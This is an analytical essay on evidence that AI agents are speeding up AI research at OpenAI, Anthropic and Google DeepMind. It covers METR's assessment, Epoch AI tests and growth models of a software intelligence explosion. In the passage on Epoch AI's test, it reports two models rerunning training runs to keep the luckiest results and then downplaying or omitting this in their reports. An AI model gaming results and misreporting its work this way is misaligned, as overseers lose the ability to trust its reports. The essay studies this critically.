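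Agents have since become more independent. Between March and October, the share of two- to four-hour tasks they completed without intervention rose from 23 to 46 percent. For four- to eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise. Researchers who have learned that agents are good at watching training runs and bad at serving code will give them more monitoring and less serving work, which will raise the success rate even if the agents stay the same.

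The most widely reported figure was that by mid-August OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. This measures running time, although it may sound like three additional researchers for each human one, as Jungco (2026) noted in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. If a researcher starts four agents and each runs for six hours, they add up to three eight-hour workdays, even if three of the four fail. By October the figure had reached 5.7 workdays per researcher, but it was still a poor measure of how much useful work the agents did.

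Spending has similar problems. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, not its own costs, and part of the increase in spending came from researchers switching to more expensive models. Still, OpenAI is short of chips, so it probably wouldn't let researchers use so many on agents that didn't help.

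A survey in the November update gives a better estimate of how much the agents help. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff or 30 percent of its compute. If that was the most they would give up, they thought six people with agents could do about as much as ten without, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is a big gain, but much smaller than 3.1 or 5.7 extra workdays would suggest. It is also based on guesses about a hypothetical trade.

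### What Anthropic's figures leave out

Anthropic's figure of 80 percent is probably a fair estimate of how much of its code Claude writes. It may be too low, since Anthropic can't trace the origin of every line and some of the rest comes from other automatic tools. But it doesn't measure Claude's share of the work well, because it counts a line in a routine test as much as a line that changes how a model learns. It also leaves out the time an engineer spends explaining what the code should do and reading the result.

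The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Agents may write more lines than necessary, and they make it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before. In March, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its best model than they would have without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because METR has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

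Reviewing all this code has become a bottleneck, so Claude now reviews it too. Anthropic tested this on old code and found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website. That is impressive, because good engineers had missed those bugs, but Claude would still have missed the other two-thirds.

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without changing what the program does. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the program was at the start, and Anthropic says it shouldn't be read as a real-world training speed-up. Engineers have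 spent years optimizing the code that trains large models. When AlphaEvolve worked on such code, it made one part of Gemini's training 23 percent faster. The test does show that Claude has become much better at this kind of work and now does it better than people.

### Closing 97 percent of a gap

Anthropic has also given agents an open research problem to work on. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and researchers study this by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. The strong model learns from the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong. Ideally, it learns the intended task without copying the mistakes.

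The scale for this problem runs from the weak model's score to the score the strong model gets when it learns from correct answers. If these were 60 and 80, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would close half the gap.

Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap, while a team of Claude agents closed 97 percent. In my example, those results would be scores of about 65 and more than 79. People chose the problem and decided how to score it, but the agents came up with the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

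The agents worked for 800 hours in total, ten times as long as two people working forty hours each. But their compute cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, and no laboratory could hire good researchers at that price, so the extra hours are a real advantage of using agents.

A more serious problem is that the result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells. The agents could measure their progress throughout, so they may have found methods that suited the models in the experiment without learning much about supervision in general. A researcher who wanted to use the result would have to redo much of the work. Even so, the experiment is the best evidence that agents can carry out a research project once people give them a question and a way to score progress.

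### Two tests that agents failed

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, which Epoch AI ran that autumn to see whether an agent could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model learns from its own mistakes. Roughly, it uses feedback on a failed attempt to work out what it should have written, then learns to write that without the feedback.

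Epoch AI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could match a human-designed method from a paper neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access, and a good existing method to beat. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, and Sol's achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain. Sol's figure rises to 35 percent on a more generous reading, but its method slowed training a lot and seems to copy earlier methods.

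Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest results. Fable 5 described these reruns in its own notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left them out of its report entirely. A person would have to check everything such an agent reports, which would use up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

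The test sets a high standard because the human method was one of the few research ideas that worked well enough to publish. Many human researchers would probably also fail to invent something as good with 3,000 hours of GPU time. But newer models did not fully match the method even when they already knew about it. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of it and got the best score. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several experiments went badly.

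Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions with no score to aim for. They found two groups of researchers with papers that were not yet public, and gave each group's question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how well people can control the personalities that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it learned from, such as records from a different hospital. The agents had six days, $3,000 for the model and additional money for GPUs. Researchers from the two groups then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

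The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agent studying personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours, when some simple tests gave positive results. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see how much was left.

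The agents did much better at programming. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all the technical problems, including rented computers that kept crashing. Before seeing any results, nine of eleven collaborators on the study had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results, which the two models in Epoch AI's test had done. The agents dropped their more exciting claims when the evidence went against them, but too quickly.

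Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions, but the papers were bad enough that these biases probably didn't decide the outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when it attempted one of the questions, though newer models might do better. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a bigger uncertainty is that nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress depends on open-ended questions like these and how much comes from improving a known score, which agents already do very well.

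### Is research taste the part that matters?

Research taste is skill in judging which problems, ideas and results are worth pursuing. Anthropic agrees that Claude has much less of it than good researchers do, but doubts that this will slow progress much. It thinks ideas like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come along only once every few years. In between, researchers make a model bigger, fix what breaks and try again, and Claude is good at that. Anthropic quotes Edison's remark that genius is 1 percent inspiration and 99 percent perspiration, and argues that the perspiration is being automated.

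Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* similarly assumes that much of AI research is "essentially reducible to the engineering of software". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote its essay, had argued in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI can already automate a major part of AI research and development.

A reader's comment on Import AI makes a good case against this. The reader expects AI to take over much of junior researchers' work in the next few years, but to speed up research only modestly if it lacks creativity. One can always try more possibilities, the reader argues, but there are so many that creativity saves an enormous amount of searching.

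Who is right depends largely on how much compute each experiment needs. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for twenty medium-sized experiments a month. It gets five improvements if it tests an experienced researcher's ideas and a quarter of them work, but only one if it tests an agent's ideas and one in twenty works. Writing the code faster doesn't help, because the chips are already in use. But if the experiments were small enough to run two thousand a month, the agent would find a hundred improvements. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest for small experiments, such as testing ways to make a program run faster, and weakest for large training runs, where every bad idea wastes a lot of compute.

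Anthropic also treats taste as a small, separate part of the work, a "single-digit fraction" that people could do while Claude does the rest. The two failed tests make me doubt this, because the agents needed judgment at almost every step. They had to decide whether a test was too small to trust, whether a bad result meant a bad idea or a mistake in the code, and when to start over. Fable 5.1 had a good method and dropped it. Prime Intellect found something similar when it had agents compete to speed up the training of a small model. None found a fundamentally new method, and the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results.

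Agents seem to be getting better at these small decisions. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude each session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, then compared the answer with what the researcher did. It rated the best model's suggestion as better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent of the time by April 2026.

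Anthropic picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so this doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than they do. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers choose badly at one decision in ten, the two results together imply that Claude would have the better suggestion at about a quarter of all decisions. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative, because every model was tested on the same moments.

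Choosing the research question seems to be harder for coding agents. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that picked its own questions and wrote five papers without any research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as possibly good enough for a workshop but not for the main track of a conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. The paper concludes that what such agents now most need to improve is their ability to find questions that matter.

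To fix this through training, a laboratory would need a way to score taste. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could ask AI reviewers for comments, and these reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, a laboratory could use their scores to train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognized a good one. The agents also responded to the comments mostly by adding caveats to their papers, when they should have changed their experiments.

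One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. While they have it, a laboratory can speed up its research by relying on its own people for taste and having agents do the rest. But the number of good researchers would still limit its progress, and Steinberger hoped a coding model would remove that limit.

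## Has AI research sped up, and by how much?

Research has probably sped up at Anthropic, where outsiders have looked most closely. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before late 2025, and guessed that AI caused most of the difference. Both estimates are very uncertain. Google DeepMind had reported weeks earlier that its own progress had not sped up significantly.

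### From more code to faster progress

Suppose a research project takes ten days, five of programming and five of thinking, reading and discussion. If an agent did all the programming instantly, the project would still take five days. On these assumptions, a coding agent could at most double the speed of research.

But researchers can also change how they work. One researcher told METR that people at Anthropic used to skip certain experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Researchers can try an idea instead of thinking as much about whether it will work.

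Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, used a standard economic formula to allow for this. If programming took half a researcher's time before AI, and the researcher now produces *M* times as much code but no more of anything else, the value of the research rises by a factor of √*M*. Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code as they used to, so the formula gives a factor of about 2.8. Kwa also tried formulas in which code replaces other work more easily or less easily, and the result hardly changed.

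An eightfold increase in lines of code may overstate the increase in useful code. If agents use 1.8 times as many lines for the same job and help less with the most important code, the gain falls to about 2x. Kwa settled on about 2.5x.

Research also needs chips for experiments, which coding agents don't supply. By a rough rule that Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, multiplying researchers' output by *U* makes research *U*^0.55 times as fast if compute stays the same. Researchers with 2.5 times the output would then make research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take 3.5 times the output. So eight times as much code could easily mean less than twice as much progress. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short" of doubling its pace.

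### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is unreliable because people are bad at judging this. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent, but the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

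The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 to measure the change. The following February, METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the original trial took 18 percent less time with AI and 47 new developers took 4 percent less, though neither result ruled out zero effect.

METR thinks the true gain was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent said they were holding back some tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that took 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine that take ten hours either way. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16 percent, but if the developer leaves out the 20-hour task, the trial will show no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour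 to $50, which probably drove more people away. Developers who ran several agents at once also couldn't easily say how long each task had taken. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that this kind of trial had become unreliable, although it believed that recent models did speed developers up.

In spring 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median worker reported being three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed can increase more than value when AI speeds up work that matters little, such as building an interactive dashboard that a research project hardly needs.

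Even the value figures may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to check public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

This makes it hard to accept the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported in March. Taken literally, it would make AI as useful as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings, at four times the speed. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt put the true gain at about 1.6, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

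### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured the models instead of the people. If research has sped up, a month of it should improve the models more than it used to.

METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full time at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free for the work.

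METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's original index puts models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model that best fit all the scores, so a model gets more credit for doing well on hard tests than for doing equally well on easy ones. In May, Epoch's index combined 37 benchmarks. Anthropic's version, the AECI, uses a different set, and Todd's best guess was that it contains more coding and more long tasks for agents. It also covers models that Anthropic has never released. METR dated these by when most employees could use them, so the data include progress that the public can't see.

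Anthropic's AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports a new trend of about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty. This assumption matters because the scale has no natural unit. Suppose three models released a year apart score 130, 140 and 150, which looks like steady progress. If the step between the last two was really twice as large as the scale assumes, the third model should have scored 160, and the pace of progress doubled. Most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally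 well, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

Most of the METR team still concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. They based this partly on evidence they could not publish, and said that a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

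### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's use of compute was already growing before October 2025, so continued growth could explain why its models kept improving, but not why they began improving faster. Compute would have had to grow faster than before to cause the acceleration, and METR had the figures to check whether it did.

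Hiring is harder to rule out. One Anthropic researcher said it was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. METR, which also had the staff numbers, thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role when the speed-up began in late 2025. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, it said the gains it could identify came from human research rather than AI assistance.

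METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. That is a share of the increase in speed, not of all the research. If progress used to go at a rate of 1 and now goes at 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without it Anthropic would be going at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR called its guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff could not agree on a figure.

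Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much researchers' output must have risen if the guess is right. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Finding better methods takes chips for experiments as well as researchers, so Cotra assumes that researchers' output must rise by the square of three, or ninefold. This is much more than the 3.5 in Kwa's calculation, partly because Cotra counts the compute for training models separately. With other reasonable assumptions the increase could be as low as fourfold, but Cotra thinks about tenfold is likely by now because the easiest improvements have already been made.

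Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff say much the same. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The calculation can also give reason to doubt METR's guess. OpenAI's staff estimated that their coding agents let each person do roughly 1.7 times as much. By Cotra's reasoning, that gain would make methods improve only 1.3 times as fast and speed up total progress by about 15 percent. So either Anthropic's researchers get far more out of AI than OpenAI's staff think they themselves do, or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

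METR may have had good evidence to settle this, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to Cotra, the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI. They also cover estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement in methods rather than in compute) and details of what might hold research back. Readers can replot the AECI scores, as dprkay did, but can't check the 80 percent figure.

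Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Its co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is believable, because a list of the methods that worked would be very useful to a competitor. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, a situation METR considered far from ideal. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

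### Did Anthropic simply catch up?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread of short posts, suggests a different cause, the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when these models had just appeared. Almost all of this speed-up came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor, but only in late 2025.

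Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist asks why agents should get the credit for Anthropic's speed-up, when the same cause may have reached Anthropic a year later. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic then caught up, so the best scores in the industry have not doubled their pace twice.

This is a strong objection. OpenAI also uses coding agents heavily, so if these agents can double the pace of progress, OpenAI's scores should have started rising faster a second time. Perhaps that second speed-up is still too recent to see, or METR's redacted evidence rules out the catch-up theory. But the public evidence that Anthropic sped up is much stronger than the public evidence that AI caused it.

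Part of the change may also have been a single jump. In dprkay's analysis, a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. That lasting speed-up would still be large, though smaller than METR's 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could be read as showing one big step at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that hard to believe, because their scores kept rising quickly afterwards.

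### Google DeepMind's steady progress

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

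The 88 percent is compatible with a large speed-up. If an engineer spends ten minutes steering a change that used to take a day, it still needs a person but takes far less time. Anthropic had not fully automated any of its research by August either, but METR found that progress had roughly doubled.

The steady index is better evidence, but Google DeepMind and Anthropic use different indexes. Anthropic's probably contains more of the coding and agent tasks on which its models have improved most. Anthropic may also have been slow before late 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration. AI could also be helping even if the pace is steady, since progress might have slowed without it.

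At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads Google's AI work, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This could be true without research speeding up, if AI is doing work that people would otherwise have done. But it doesn't quite match the October explanation that Argon's high score came from compute and organization. The claim also comes from an interview, which is weaker evidence than a report with measurements.

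The companies probably differ somewhat. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's speed-up also appears on Epoch's ordinary index, so Anthropic's choice of tests did not create it. But two private indexes can't show how large the difference is. METR could measure it by doing the same study at Google DeepMind and scoring both companies' unreleased models on the same tests.

### Benchmarks, the share sale and the word "self"

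Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that METR relied on tests whose answers a computer can check. Companies train their models on this kind of task, so better scores need not mean that the models have improved in other ways that research requires. METR partly agrees, since it limits its estimate to well-specified tasks and calls the link to wider abilities uncertain. The tests are also becoming less useful as models approach the highest possible scores. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

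The objection is weaker against a laboratory that builds a coding model first, because it mostly wants better performance on well-specified work, at least at first. Twice the progress on that work would be valuable even if the models became no better at choosing research questions, but it would not show that they were approaching general intelligence twice as fast.

Salvaggio also points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. News that its progress had doubled could attract buyers. Salvaggio describes the study as commissioned by Anthropic, but *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. METR also had sole control of its methods and conclusions.

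Anthropic's earlier statements don't look like an attempt to impress investors. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version of the same document, Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate was just under 2, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using one of the indicators in that document, METR calculated that progress was 1.97 times as fast. A company trying to sell shares would have had good reason to round up, but Anthropic also had a reason to stay below 2, because its safety policy treats a doubling as a warning sign.

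Salvaggio's last question is what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Kavukcuoglu used the term for AI that helps people build the next model, while Good imagined a machine that designs better machines without people. METR found evidence only of AI helping people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life."

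The distinction matters because Salvaggio doubts that a system could keep improving on its own. Agents that run on the same model share the same training, so they may keep choosing similar tasks and repeating one another's ideas. People at Anthropic still choose the research directions and bring in outside ideas, which should reduce this problem. It would get worse if agents took over those choices too, as Steinberger hoped they would.

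## Would faster research keep getting faster?

Doubling the pace of research once would give a laboratory a big lead, but Good's intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising. It will keep rising if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding the next one slows it down. Published estimates put these two effects close to equal. The estimates are weakest on experiments, which need chips as well as researchers, so an intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips is probably less likely than they suggest.

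### The work that agents don't speed up

Suppose agents take over a share *p* of the work in a research project and do it *k* times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. If agents do 60 percent of the work ten times faster, a 100-hour project takes 46 hours, 6 for the agents' work and 40 for everything else, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. If the agents did their share a hundred times faster, the project would still go only about 2.46 times as fast. No agent could raise the speedup above 2.5, because the other 40 hours would remain.

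Agents speed up research much more by taking over more of the work than by doing the same work faster. If agents did 90 percent of the project at ten times the speed, it would take 19 hours and go 5.3 times as fast. So research can keep speeding up only if agents keep taking over tasks that people still do. The real limit is a little less strict than the one in the formula, since researchers can change their mix of work.

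### When each doubling comes sooner

To see what happens after the first gain, economists use a growth model. Let S be the level of a laboratory's AI software, measured by how much useful work a chip can do with it, and let R be the research effort. The growth rate of S is then proportional to:

R^λ · S^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes software improve only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) represents ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, once the software is twice as good, the same effort improves it only 71 percent as fast.

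In this model, a one-time speed-up fades. Suppose AI doubles the pace of software progress but then gets no better at helping, while the number of researchers grows 2.3-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff has. With λ at 0.6, the pace would fall to about 1.4 times normal after a year and 1.2 times after two, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To hold the pace at double, research effort would have to grow about 5.3-fold a year, so AI would have to help more every year.

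The outlook changes if AI does the research itself. When software becomes twice as good, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R doubles along with S. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the extra effort multiplies the pace by 1.52 and the greater difficulty multiplies it by 0.71. The net factor is 1.07, so each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. If β is 0.86 and λ is still 0.6, the difficulty multiplies the pace by 0.55, the net factor is 0.84, and each doubling takes about 20 percent longer than the one before.

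Growth therefore accelerates only when λ/β is above 1. If the first doubling takes six months, the two cases look like this:

| λ and β | λ/β | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 1.2 | 6, 5.6, 5.2, 4.9 | 3.7 years |
| 0.6 and 0.86 | 0.7 | 6, 7.2, 8.6, 10.3 | 12.8 years |

At a constant pace, ten doublings, which make the software roughly a thousand times better, would take five years. In the accelerating case, a laboratory could hardly tell the first year or two from steady progress. On paper, infinitely many doublings would fit into seven and a half years, though some physical limit would stop the acceleration first. In the slowing case, the software still becomes a thousand times better in about thirteen years.

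### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers usually estimate the ratio from historical data, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The ratio was 1 if efficiency doubled once each time effort doubled, and 2 if it doubled twice.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made the best-known case that the ratio is high enough. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson) argues that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden later made a separate estimate. Epoch AI published estimates by Erdil and colleagues, and later by Ho and Whitfill. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) compares all of these with a new estimate.

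| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in several domains | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

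Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Chess programs and vision systems may also be poor guides to language models.

Tadepalli's figure depends heavily on one uncertain number, the rate of efficiency growth. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the staff of the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of these growth rates is 1.07. But the main evidence for the 2.5 comes from a small set of open models over a short period, and published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of the runs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs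 with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

In this model, research keeps getting faster only if efficiency improves and AI takes over a growing share of research tasks. If AI's share stops growing, the work left to people limits the speed of research, as in the bottleneck formula. Without efficiency gains, a fixed number of chips would do less of each task as AI took on more of them.

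To estimate how quickly AI is taking over tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before, which is easily fast enough for an explosion even after subtracting the progress due to bigger training runs.

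That seems too optimistic to me. It assumes that longer tasks are harder, and METR measures the horizon on tasks with a clear definition of success. A researcher may need only ten minutes to decide whether to trust a surprising result, but agents are still bad at that kind of task.

Some methods also work better in larger models, which can make the ratio look too high. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. But some of that gain appears only because the second run was larger. With the 2025 amount of compute, the new methods might be only 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones, which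 is the relevant figure if the number of chips is fixed.

A correction of that size would cut the ratio by about a quarter, for example from 1.2 to 0.9. Davidson thinks the real correction is small, because companies probably compare each model with one that is only a few months older, and training runs don't grow much in that time. Davidson is guessing about how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the figures that would settle it.

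A ratio above 1 doesn't determine how far an explosion would go. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden guess that after full automation there is about a 60 percent chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years' worth. They include a limit on how good software can become, which is one reason their forecast doesn't grow without bound.

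### Experiments need chips

The main objection to an explosion on fixed compute is that researchers still have to test their ideas. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments. Its chips are used only to run the AI researchers, who never wait for a training run to finish.

Kwa uses a rule from Greenblatt that doubling researchers' output makes research only 46 percent faster if the chips for experiments stay the same. If that's right, growth on fixed compute accelerates only when λ/β is above about 1.8, not 1. Of the central values in the table, only Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models is that high.

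Supporters of the explosion argument reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. If this happened with every experiment, the threshold would fall back to 1. The reply works well for small experiments, but less well when a laboratory needs to know whether an idea will help its next and best model, because the only sure test may be a training run nearly as large as that model's own.

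In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which is how well one can replace the other. When the elasticity is close to zero, the two inputs are like drivers and trucks, and hiring more drivers doesn't help once every truck has one. When it is high, a company short of one input can make up for it with the other.

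Whitfill and Wu's main model gave a high elasticity, which means that a large number of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. When they changed the model to account for frontier experiments needing more and more compute, the elasticity fell to about zero. The change matters because laboratories now have far more chips per researcher than they used to, which may mean that chips have been replacing people or only that each experiment has become bigger. Whitfill and Wu also had poor data on wages and research compute, so their results are stronger evidence that economists know little about this question than they are for either answer.

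Five researchers at leading AI companies gave estimates between these extremes. Interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had replaced each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labor. The researchers expected AI progress to become between 2 and 20 times as fast, though they were very unsure. They thought that experiments would limit the speedup. Under Greenblatt's rule, research would become about 42 times as fast, so they expected a tighter bottleneck than the rule implies, at least for such an enormous increase in labor.

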